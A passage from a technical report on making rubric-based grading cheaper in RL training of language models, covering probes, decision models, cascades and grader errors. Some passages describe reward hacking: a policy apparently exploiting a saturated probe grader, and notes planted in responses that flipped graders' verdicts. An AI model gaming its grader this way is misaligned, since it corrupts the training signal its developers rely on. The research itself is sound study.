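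The sizes of these losses are uncertain. Only 17% of the coding criteria in the full benchmark are unmet, so the tested fifth should contain about 29 unmet criteria, spread over four equally weighted categories. Changing the verdict on one of them can move the overall score by nearly 2 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost points with two and four criteria per call but gained 6.6 points with three. Still, losses of 20 to 35 points in several graders are too large and too consistent to be chance. Peng and colleagues attribute them to the grader having to check several requirements at once against evidence scattered through a long record of edits, failures and repairs.

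A shared call also looks most attractive for long trajectories, because each separate call has to include the 49,000 tokens again. Prefix caching avoids most of that repeated work and still lets the grader assess one criterion at a time.

### Whole-rubric grading in training

Lower grader accuracy matters only if the trained policy ends up worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured both grader accuracy and policy quality. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO and eight rollouts per prompt. The training grader was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

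The training questions came from RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, the medical and science datasets of *Rubrics as Rewards*. After medical training, each policy answered HealthBench prompts and 500 held-out RaR-Medicine questions. After science training, it answered 500 held-out RaR-Science questions and prompts from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions from 75 fields. GPT-OSS-120B graded all the evaluation answers. The table gives the average rubric score in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

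| Policy | Training grader | Calls | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | single-criterion | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 26.6 ± 0.4 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 30.2 ± 0.3 |
| | | whole-rubric | 14.3 ± 0.5 | 23.9 ± 0.5 | 33.2 ± 0.6 | 30.6 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | single-criterion | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 33.4 ± 0.6 |
| | | whole-rubric | 15.5 ± 1.3 | 27.0 ± 0.3 | 36.2 ± 0.8 | 33.5 ± 0.7 |
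| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | single-criterion | 26.0 ± 0.5 | 31.3 ± 0.8 | 55.8 ± 0.6 | 51.6 ± 0.5 |
| | | whole-rubric | 25.2 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.3 | 54.7 ± 0.3 | 49.4 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | single-criterion | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 32.1 ± 0.4 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 52.2 ± 0.7 |
| | | whole-rubric | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 0.6 | 52.1 ± 1.3 |

Whole-rubric grading had the higher mean in only 6 of the 16 comparisons, by at most 0.6 points. Single-criterion grading led by up to 3.9 points. Averaged over both policies and all test sets, whole-rubric grading lowered scores by 1.2 points with the 3B grader and 0.4 points with the 20B grader.

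Many of the individual differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The HealthBench scores of 15.8 and 15.5, for example, have standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.3. The clearest losses occurred with the 3B grader, on RaR-Medicine for the smaller policy and RaR-Science for the larger one, where the gap is more than four times the standard deviation. In a further test with a 7B policy and a 7B grader, each format scored higher on two of the four test sets.

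Zhang and colleagues also compared the graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Whole-rubric calls lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They made the 3B grader more lenient, so it correctly accepted more met criteria but also wrongly accepted more unmet ones. Its leniency increased most for criteria in the first and middle parts of the rubric and least near the end, so the order of the criteria can change the reward. The 20B grader changed much less.

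Whole-rubric grading also produced more tied rewards. Zhang and colleagues measured ties in two ways. The first is the share of rollout pairs in a group with equal rewards. If six of eight rollouts earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The second is the share of *uniform* groups, in which all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

With the 3B grader on science questions, tied pairs rose from 26% to 64% and uniform groups from 3% to 34% for the 1.7B policy. For the 1.5B policy, uniform groups rose from 5% to 25%. In the other six settings, the share of uniform groups rose by at most 3.3 points.

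Ties like these can cancel part of the saving. If a system discards uniform groups and samples replacements, and a third of its groups are uniform, it must generate and grade about 1.5 times as many groups to fill a batch. If whole-rubric calls halve the grading cost per rollout, the extra grading cancels about half of that saving, and generating the extra rollouts also takes time.

### Shorter replies

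Because output makes up so much of the cost, a team may save more by shortening each verdict than by combining calls. In the runs above, the grader wrote a short critique and then marked the criterion as met or not met. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other formats, each with one criterion per call: a verdict with no critique, a verdict followed by a critique, and a rating from 0 to 10. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover both policies and all four test sets.

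| Format | Qwen2.5-3B as grader | GPT-OSS-20B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Critique, then verdict, whole-rubric calls | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Verdict only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Verdict, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

Leaving out the critique did not lower the policies' scores on average. With the 3B grader, the average rose slightly, although some individual scores fell. Placing the critique after the verdict worked best with this grader and beat the usual critique-first order in all eight comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader can write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict. With the 20B grader, the three formats that use met-or-unmet verdicts differed by less than 0.3 points on average.

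A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can't affect a verdict that comes before it. The advantage of "verdict, then critique" over "verdict only" must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. A team can also ask for the verdict first and stop the reply there without changing the verdict. If this cut the output per criterion from 100 tokens to 10, Luna's bill for the illustrative run would fall from $393 to about $260 with single-criterion calls, and from $200 to about $67 with whole-rubric calls.

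This saving works only if the grader replies without reasoning first, and larger graders may need to reason. In tests by Pan and colleagues, writing an explanation before the verdict improved the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 by 7 to 9 points. Those graders are far stronger than a 3B model, and the criteria were hard cases on which four models, including GPT-4.1, had disagreed. A team can find out whether its own grader needs to reason by comparing both formats on a few hundred criteria with known verdicts.

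Ratings from 0 to 10 take about as many tokens as met-or-unmet verdicts, so they save nothing directly. But they reduced the number of tied rollout pairs in all eight settings. With the 20B grader, training with ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though the grader's ratings agreed less well with the three stronger models than its verdicts did. With the 3B grader, the benefit was inconsistent. The published rating prompt lists the score before the explanation, so some of the effect may come from that order.

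Reducing ties does not reliably improve the policy. When the 20B grader judged answers to medical questions without writing critiques, all responses tied in 39% of the 1.7B policy's groups, compared with 6% when it wrote a critique first. The trained policies still scored almost the same, 26.2 and 26.1 on HealthBench and 32.3 and 32.1 on RaR-Medicine. The tie counts come from the first 80 steps of one run, which may partly explain the mismatch.

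Zhang and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they did not test whether using ratings or putting verdicts first would offset the loss from whole-rubric calls.

### Grading only some of the criteria

Many verdicts don't help compare rollouts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports that, in the groups measured, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every rollout. A grader could skip many of these criteria if the system could predict which ones they were. The paper's method, Rubric Response Theory, predicts them with a model from educational testing, where examiners have long chosen questions to suit the student.

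The model assumes that each rollout i has one hidden quality, zᵢ. Each criterion j has a *difficulty* bⱼ, the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of meeting it, and a *discrimination* aⱼ, which sets how sharply that chance rises with quality:

P(rollout i meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(zᵢ − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works on new rubrics.

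After grading, the system estimates the quality that best explains a rollout's verdicts, starting from the assumption that most rollouts lie near zero. This estimate replaces the share of points as the reward. Suppose three criteria have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, all with discrimination 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. A rollout that misses only the hardest criterion gets an estimate of 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. An ordinary rubric reward with equal weights would give both two thirds.

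To choose criteria, the method uses *Fisher information*, which measures how much a verdict is expected to reveal about quality:

Iⱼ(z) = aⱼ² φ(u)² / [Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))], where u = aⱼ(z − bⱼ)

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. With discrimination 1, a criterion carries 0.64 units of information about a rollout whose quality equals its difficulty, 0.44 if they are one unit apart and 0.13 if they are two apart. A criterion that is far too easy or far too hard provides little information because its verdict is nearly certain in advance. Doubling the discrimination raises the peak to 2.5 but narrows it, so a criterion two units away carries almost no information.

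Adaptive selection then works as a loop:

1. Estimate the quality of every rollout in the group from the verdicts so far.
2. For each ungraded criterion, add up its information over all the rollouts.
3. Grade every rollout on the criterion with the highest total.
4. Repeat until the budget of criteria runs out.

The main experiments trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the grader. The table shows the average percentage of rubric points that the trained policies earned.

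| Criteria graded | How they were chosen | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | Share of points | 73.8 |
| All | | Estimated quality | 75.2 |
| 80% | Adaptively | Estimated quality | 74.9 |
| Half | Adaptively | Estimated quality | 73.9 |
| Half | At random | Estimated quality | 73.2 |
| Half | At random | Share of points | 71.4 |

With half the criteria, the adaptive method matched ordinary GRPO with full grading, but it scored 1.3 points lower than full grading with the same new reward. Much of its success comes from that reward, which added 1.8 points among the runs that graded half the criteria. Adaptive selection added another 0.7 points in those runs, which could be chance because each condition had only one training run.

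The result may also depend on the policy. With full grading, using the estimated quality as the reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B when the network kept learning during training. It made almost no difference for Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so those policies would have almost no gain to offset the loss from grading less.

A team that wants to stay close to the advantages from full grading can skip fewer criteria. On rollouts from trained policies, adaptive selection could skip 21% of criteria and keep a 95% correlation with those advantages, compared with 10% for random selection.

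Grading half the criteria cut the median grading time by 49% to 50% and the time for a whole step by 24% to 29%, so grading must have taken roughly half of each step or a little more. Grading fewer criteria might save less time when the grader has spare capacity, because the loop has to wait for one criterion's verdicts before it chooses the next. Prefix caching also reduces the benefit. In the illustrative run with caching, grading four criteria instead of eight would cut the tokens processed per rollout by 32%, from 2,500 to 1,700.

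Selection by information can also miss safety failures. If almost every rollout meets an important criterion, such as a warning about a dangerous dose, grading it provides little information, so the method tends to skip it. The reward might then not fall if the policy stopped giving the warning. A team could grade such criteria every time and apply the budget only to the rest. The model also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises, which doesn't hold if a rubric rewards both completeness and brevity.

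### Training without a grader

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the grader from the training loop. The method relies on models answering much better when they can see the rubric. With the rubric in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33% to 78%. Training is meant to teach the model to answer that way without the rubric.

The method uses two copies of the policy. The *student*, the copy being trained, receives only the prompt and generates one rollout. The *teacher*, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the prompt, the rubric and the student's rollout. At each position in the rollout, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The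 student therefore gets a separate signal for each token, whereas GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

For policies that reason before they answer, the update excludes the reasoning tokens. The teacher's reasoning can refer to the rubric, and a student that learned to imitate that reasoning would refer to a rubric it had never seen. Excluding these tokens improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

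Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO on four Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-5.4 to grade the final answers. GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and calls to GPT-4o-mini that each covered the whole rubric. Self-distillation improved medical scores by an average of 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, against 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most results come from a single run, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences below one point as ties. Self-distillation needed a sixteenth as many rollouts and avoided about 1.0 million grader calls in the medical run and 1.6 million in the science run. Results for individual models varied more. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 3.4 points from GRPO and nothing from self-distillation, while Qwen3-8B did better with self-distillation on all four test sets.

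Without a grader, the team can't see which criteria the policy meets during training. Rezaei and colleagues still used one every 50 steps to choose the best version of each model. The teacher also limits what the student can learn, because it is the original model given the rubric. If that model writes poor answers even with the rubric, the student has little to learn from it. GRPO can reward a good answer that the original model would rarely have produced. In some settings, GRPO with a stronger grader than GPT-4o-mini beat self-distillation, but using GRPO brings back all the grader calls.

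## Graders that return a probability instead of written text

A team can keep the grader in the training loop and still avoid generating most of its output tokens. Before a language model writes a verdict, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can read the verdict from those probabilities, or from the activations that produce them, with little more computation than it takes to process the prompt.

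### Three ways to get a verdict

A grader usually writes its verdict as text, and a program then extracts the decision. The extraction can fail if the grader doesn't follow the requested format.

A *log-probability* grader gets a prompt that ends where the answer should begin. The software then compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

Δ = log P(Yes | x, y, c) − log P(No | x, y, c)

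p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Here x is the prompt, y the rollout and c the criterion. If "Yes" has probability 0.6, "No" has 0.2 and other words account for the remaining 0.2, then Δ is 1.10 and p is 0.75.

A *probe* doesn't use the model's vocabulary at all. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the hidden state of the prompt's last token can reflect everything before it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers:

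p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training uses verdicts from a stronger grader as examples and adjusts only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged.

| Method | Output tokens per verdict | Labeled verdicts needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Generated verdict | one to several hundred | none |
| Log-probability | at most one | none |
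| Probe | none | hundreds to thousands |

All three methods take the same input. In the illustrative run with prefix caching, dropping the written verdicts would cut the tokens processed per rollout from 2,500 to 1,700. If the team also replaced the 8B grader with a 1.7B one, grading would go from 2.1 times the policy's computation to about 0.3 times. A probe needs access to hidden states, so it works only with a model the team runs itself.

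The probability p can replace the met-or-unmet verdict in the reward formula. Two rollouts that both meet a criterion then get different rewards if the grader is surer about one of them. *SERPO* (2026) describes a training method that uses probabilities to avoid the ties that yes-or-no verdicts create. Its grader still has to generate reasoning before the system reads the probabilities of the two verdict tokens. The training runs in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) used a version that needs less compute, in which the grader outputs a single "Yes" or "No" token with no reasoning. The grader ran on one GPU and the policy on two.

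### Small graders on fixed answers

Xie and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,500 science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each question had two answers, the dataset's reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B, and GPT-4o judged every answer on every criterion. They trained the probes on 1,000 questions, chose the layer and the threshold using another 200, and tested on the last 300.

The scores below are macro-F1. F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria it marks "met". Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for "unmet", so a grader can't score well by marking every criterion "met".

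| Grader | Generated verdict | Log-probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest probe beat the largest generative grader by a wide margin. When the 1.7B model generated its verdicts, most of its errors were false positives. These made up 34% of all its decisions, compared with 7% for the probe. For example, one criterion required an answer to state that stars convert hydrogen into helium by nuclear fusion and to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. One answer included only the first part. The generative grader accepted it, apparently because it mentioned the right topic, and the probe rejected it.

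The labels account for part of the probe's lead. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.7B model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its generated verdicts improved from 0.443 to 0.708. On a second benchmark, with a fixed format of six criteria per question, generated verdicts reached 90.2% weighted accuracy after the same fine-tuning, compared with 87.5% for the probe. The log-probability grader used no labels and kept a cutoff of p = 0.5, whereas the probe's cutoff was tuned.

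A probe needs few labels. The 1.7B probe reached 0.767 with 50 training questions (about 750 verdicts) and 0.805 with 100. Layers in the second half of the network worked about equally well.

The probe was less reliable on answers from unfamiliar models. When Xie and colleagues added answers from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B to the test questions, the probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741. The probe had agreed with GPT-4o on 84% of the original answers, which made up half of the enlarged test set. Overall agreement was 75%, so agreement on the new answers must have been only about 65%. A policy's answers change during training, so a probe that works well at the start of a run may need checking later.

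### A 1.7B probe as the training grader

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, with four rollouts per prompt. Only the training grader differed between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each policy's answers to 100 held-out questions.

| Training grader | Policy's rubric score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
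| 0.6B probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B generative grader | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy at a much lower grading cost. Its training labels, 3,766 verdicts on 500 answers, cost about $2.43.

| | 1.7B probe | 8B generative grader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total grader time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
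| Grader time for 50 validation answers | 31.1 s | 492.0 s | 15.8 |
| Elapsed time of the run | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min | 1.26 |

The probe saved more than 22 grader-hours but only 2 hours and 20 minutes of elapsed time, because grader calls ran in parallel and the rest of each step took as long as before.

The speed-up has several causes. The 8B model has 4.7 times as many parameters, and generating text is slower than reading a hidden state. The generative grader's published prompt also puts the criterion before the answer, which limits prefix caching, while the probe's prompt puts the criterion last. The timings don't show how much each difference contributed.

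The comparison of policy quality also changes both the grader's size and how it returns a verdict. At 8B, where only the method changed, the probe trained a worse policy than generated verdicts, 0.506 against 0.594. Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy with a 1.7B generative grader, so the benefit of a probe at that size is unknown, though the generative grader's weak verdicts on fixed answers suggest it could be large.

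### Why the larger probes trained worse policies

On the fixed answers, the 4B and 8B probes were slightly more accurate than the 1.7B one, but they trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suspect *saturation*, which means that the probe gives nearly every rollout the maximum reward and leaves GRPO little to compare. They examined eight groups of four rollouts from the end of three runs:

| Training grader | Mean reward | Mean standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
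|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B generative grader | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

Saturation could do more harm than weakening the signal, because the policy would still receive full-sized updates based on reward differences that may be noise. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0.9990, 0.9995, 0.9995 and 1.0000 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

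The evidence for this explanation is weak. Eight groups per run is a small sample, and there are no figures for the 4B probe. Because the measurements come from the end of training, saturation could be a result of the problem rather than its cause. The 8B probe gave its policy's rollouts an average score of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the trained policy 0.506, so the policy may have learned to score well with the probe without giving better answers. One of the policy's answers repeated fragments of the chat format, and GPT-4o gave it zero.

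Overfitting is another possible cause. The hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, and the 8B probe was trained on roughly 3,400 verdicts. A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit those examples almost perfectly and become overconfident. Overfitting would also explain why the larger probes did well in the earlier test on fixed answers, where they had several times as many labels. Training the 8B probe on more labels and repeating the run would test this.

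The differences could also be partly due to chance. Each grader had one training run, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of 100 test questions. The intervals for the 1.7B and 4B probes overlap widely.

### How well the result holds up

GPT-4o both labeled the probes' training data and scored the trained policies. Training with the probes could therefore push the policy toward GPT-4o's scoring tendencies, which the 8B generative grader was not trained on. This would raise the probe's score without making the policy's answers better, and the probe's lead of 0.049 over the generative grader is small enough for the effect to matter.

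Xie and colleagues checked the result with a human audit, in which members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 cases and the untrained policy in 6, called 13 ties, and couldn't decide on 9. Where both the humans and GPT-4o had a preference, they agreed in 69 of 72 cases. The audit confirms that training improved the policy. It doesn't test whether the probe was a better training grader than the 8B model, because it left out the policy trained with that model.

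The probe-trained policy also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions have known answers, so GPT-4o's preferences matter little. The gain is about 10 questions out of 198, and again there is no figure for the policy trained with the generative grader. All the runs used the same policy model and the same set of science questions.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that probes can work as rewards. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B to correct or retract false claims in its own answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label examples using web search, trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict the labels, and used the probes for the main part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini each time.

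After training, the policy's own answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations. The reduction reached 58% when the system also detected suspect claims while the policy was writing, sampled 32 corrections for each one and inserted the best. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues didn't train a policy with Gemini as the grader, so their results show that the probes cost less but not whether they reduced quality. As in the science experiment, the model that labeled the probes' data also judged the final results.

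### Decision models

A *decision model* grades in a similar way, without the team having to train a probe. It takes a text, a question and a fixed set of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer. *Our Own Jev* (2026) explains that these models get the probabilities in a single pass, either from the model's output or from a small added component that reads its hidden states.

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, the first well-known decision model, on September 15, 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence, reports that TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B, costs $0.02 per million input tokens. Both models judge all the criteria for an answer in one request. At those prices, the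 illustrative run would cost about $11 with Jev and $5 with the Decider, compared with $200 for whole-rubric calls to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether decision models can replace generative graders. They collected 5,003 judgments, each of one text on one criterion, in nine test sets with human ratings. Jev graded everything for $0.063 in 29 seconds. The three generative graders cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, across single-criterion and whole-rubric calls. The table below gives percent accuracy on five of the test sets, with single-criterion calls for the generative graders.

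| Test set | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, met or unmet | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench replies, met or unmet | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Essays by language learners, 5 levels | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| Assistant replies, 5 levels | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| Long answers to lay questions, 3–4 levels | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |

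There were 27 comparisons for each decision model, one with each generative grader on each test set. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. The Decider was significantly better in eight and significantly worse in five. Many of the other comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't establish that the graders are equally good.

Jev did relatively well on the two test sets with met-or-unmet criteria, which are the closest to rubric training. Graded scales were hard for nearly every grader. On the assistant replies, a baseline that gives every reply the same ratings scores 60.0%, and only the Decider beat it. The Decider's training data included human ratings from the same dataset, which may have helped.

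Other tests are less favorable to Jev. The price gap was much smaller in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), where Jev cost $0.10 per 1,000 judgments, GPT-6 Luna $0.32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash $2.00. Jev's chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels was 0.38, compared with 0.56 and 0.64 for the two generative graders.

Decision models also do worse when a verdict requires working out the right answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 of them on pairs of responses in which one is correct. Jev chose the correct response 82.3% of the time, close to GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%) but well below GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%). Jev's accuracy rose to 91.4% when GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each prompt and Jev only had to check responses against it.

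Reference answers suit GRPO because all the rollouts in a group can share one. In a test with 16 responses per prompt, writing one reference and making 16 calls to Jev cost $0.0051 per prompt, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. A reference works best when a prompt has a single correct answer, and many rubric prompts don't.

Subramanian also put a note to the grader in the wrong response of each pair. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of the most vulnerable model's, but at most 5% for five of the others. A team should test its grader for this weakness before training, since a policy could learn to write such notes if they raise its reward.

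### Shared errors

Rao and Callison-Burch found that generative graders and decision models mostly make the same mistakes, even though only generative graders can reason before they answer. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the graders agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

The overlap was greatest where the decision model was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven test sets, 84 in total, and looked up the three generative graders' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer. To estimate how many would match by chance, they measured how often each grader gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. By that estimate, 50% would match. For the Decider's confident errors, 87% of verdicts matched, compared with 48% expected by chance. More expensive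 models from the same three vendors repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors.

Some of these "errors" may reflect ambiguous labels. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on judgments the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the graders' instructions. Whatever the cause, agreement between a decision model and a generative grader is weak evidence that a verdict is right. The median verdict of several graders was also never significantly more accurate than the verdict of the best single one.

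### Passing uncertain cases to a larger grader

A *cascade* runs a cheap grader on every case. It keeps the grader's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to a more expensive grader, the *fallback*. If the cheap grader costs almost nothing and 20% of cases go to the fallback, grading costs about 80% less than using the fallback for every case.

A gain in accuracy is harder to achieve. The cascade and the fallback give the same verdict on every case passed upward, so they can differ only on the cases that the cheap grader keeps:

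gain over the fallback = (kept cases that only the cheap grader gets right − kept cases that only the fallback gets right) / all cases

Suppose a cascade handles 1,000 cases and keeps the cheap grader's verdict on 700. If only the cheap grader is right on 20 of those 700 and only the fallback is right on 15, the cascade is half a percentage point more accurate than the fallback alone. Cases where both graders make the same mistake don't affect this difference. The generative graders were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was confident, and those are the verdicts a cascade keeps. On each graded-scale test set, the best cascade kept at most 14 judgments that only Jev got right.

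Rao and Callison-Burch replayed cascades using the recorded verdicts, with the same three generative graders as fallbacks. Cascades that started with Jev gained at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, and those that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7. These figures are optimistic because they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure the gains. When they chose thresholds on separate data and used single-criterion calls, Jev's cascades gained at most 1.5 points and fell below the best single grader on six of the nine test sets.

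On seven test sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best generative grader for less than half the cost, and on the chemistry answers it did so for only 7% of the cost. When the generative graders used whole-rubric calls, which are cheaper, the cascade halved the cost on only four test sets.

A much stronger fallback leads to a similar conclusion. Subramanian sent cases that decision models were uncertain about to Claude Opus 5.5. On a benchmark of instruction following, sending 17% of the cases to Opus matched the 91.7% accuracy of Opus alone. On the harder pairs that test correctness, sending 60% to Opus reached 92.3%, still below the 94.4% of Opus alone.

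These tests used fixed answers, and training adds complications. Answers sent to the fallback grader get their verdicts later, which could delay the end of a step. If the fallback is stricter than the cheap grader, a rollout could also lose reward because the cheap grader's verdict on it was uncertain, while a similar rollout in the same group keeps a lenient verdict.

### Training with a decision model

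Rao and Callison-Burch did not train any policies, so their results don't show how well Jev or the Decider would work as a training grader. The closest available test uses a different decision model and mathematics problems instead of rubrics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a decision model that their own company, FuturixAI, built on Qwen3.8-27B. The decision model estimated the probability that each final answer was correct without seeing the reference answer.

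They first adjusted these probabilities to match how often answers were really correct, using 1,024 labeled answers from other models:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here p is the original probability, r is the reward, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The function σ reverses the logit, and the labeled answers determine a and b. For comparison, a log-probability grader used the same base model, prompt and adjustment method. After 100 steps, the policies scored as follows on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

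| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Log-probability grader | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Known correct answers | 76.9% |

The decision model's lead of 1.3 points over the log-probability grader was not statistically significant (95% interval from −0.5 to +3.1). Its probabilities had about half the average error (0.074 against 0.141), but GRPO can use only part of that advantage because it compares answers to the same prompt. A grader that scores them all too low by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all incorrect, so there was little to rank.

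Agnihotri and Kapoor used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny differences between saturated rewards produce tiny updates. This avoids the problem that may have affected the 8B probe.

The decision model was less reliable on difficult problems. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy usually failed, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained in this run scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from known answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest adjusting the probabilities using about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, but they have not tested this in training.

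## How grading errors reach the trained model

The 8B probe was more accurate than the 1.7B probe on fixed answers but trained a worse policy. Average accuracy doesn't show which rollouts a grader's errors favor, and an error affects training only if it changes the relative scores of rollouts for the same prompt.

### Errors that treat all rollouts alike

Suppose that a grader marks a criterion as met with probability a if the rollout meets it, and with probability b if it doesn't. A perfect grader has a = 1 and b = 0. If c is the true verdict, 1 for met and 0 for unmet, the expected verdict is

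E[verdict] = b + (a − b) × c

If a and b are the same for every criterion and every rollout, the equation also holds for the whole reward. Let rᵢ* be the reward that a perfect grader would give rollout i. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant b:

E[rᵢ − mean(r)] = (a − b) × (rᵢ* − mean(r*))

The remainder is the true difference between rollouts, shrunk to a − b times its size, plus random error. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards restores the advantages to full size but also enlarges the random error.

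For example, take a rubric with eight equally weighted criteria and two rollouts, one that truly meets five of them and one that meets four. If the grader's errors are independent, the scores compare as follows:

| Grader | Expected lead of the better rollout | Standard deviation of the lead | Better rollout scores higher | Tie | Worse rollout scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (a = 0.95, b = 0.05) | 0.90 criteria | 0.87 | 72.3% | 22.5% | 5.2% |
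| Lenient (a = 0.90, b = 0.30) | 0.60 criteria | 1.51 | 53.0% | 24.2% | 22.8% |

If a tie counts as half a win, the better rollout ranks first with probability 0.84 under the accurate grader and 0.65 under the lenient one. A normal approximation, Φ(expected lead / standard deviation), gives 0.85 and 0.65.

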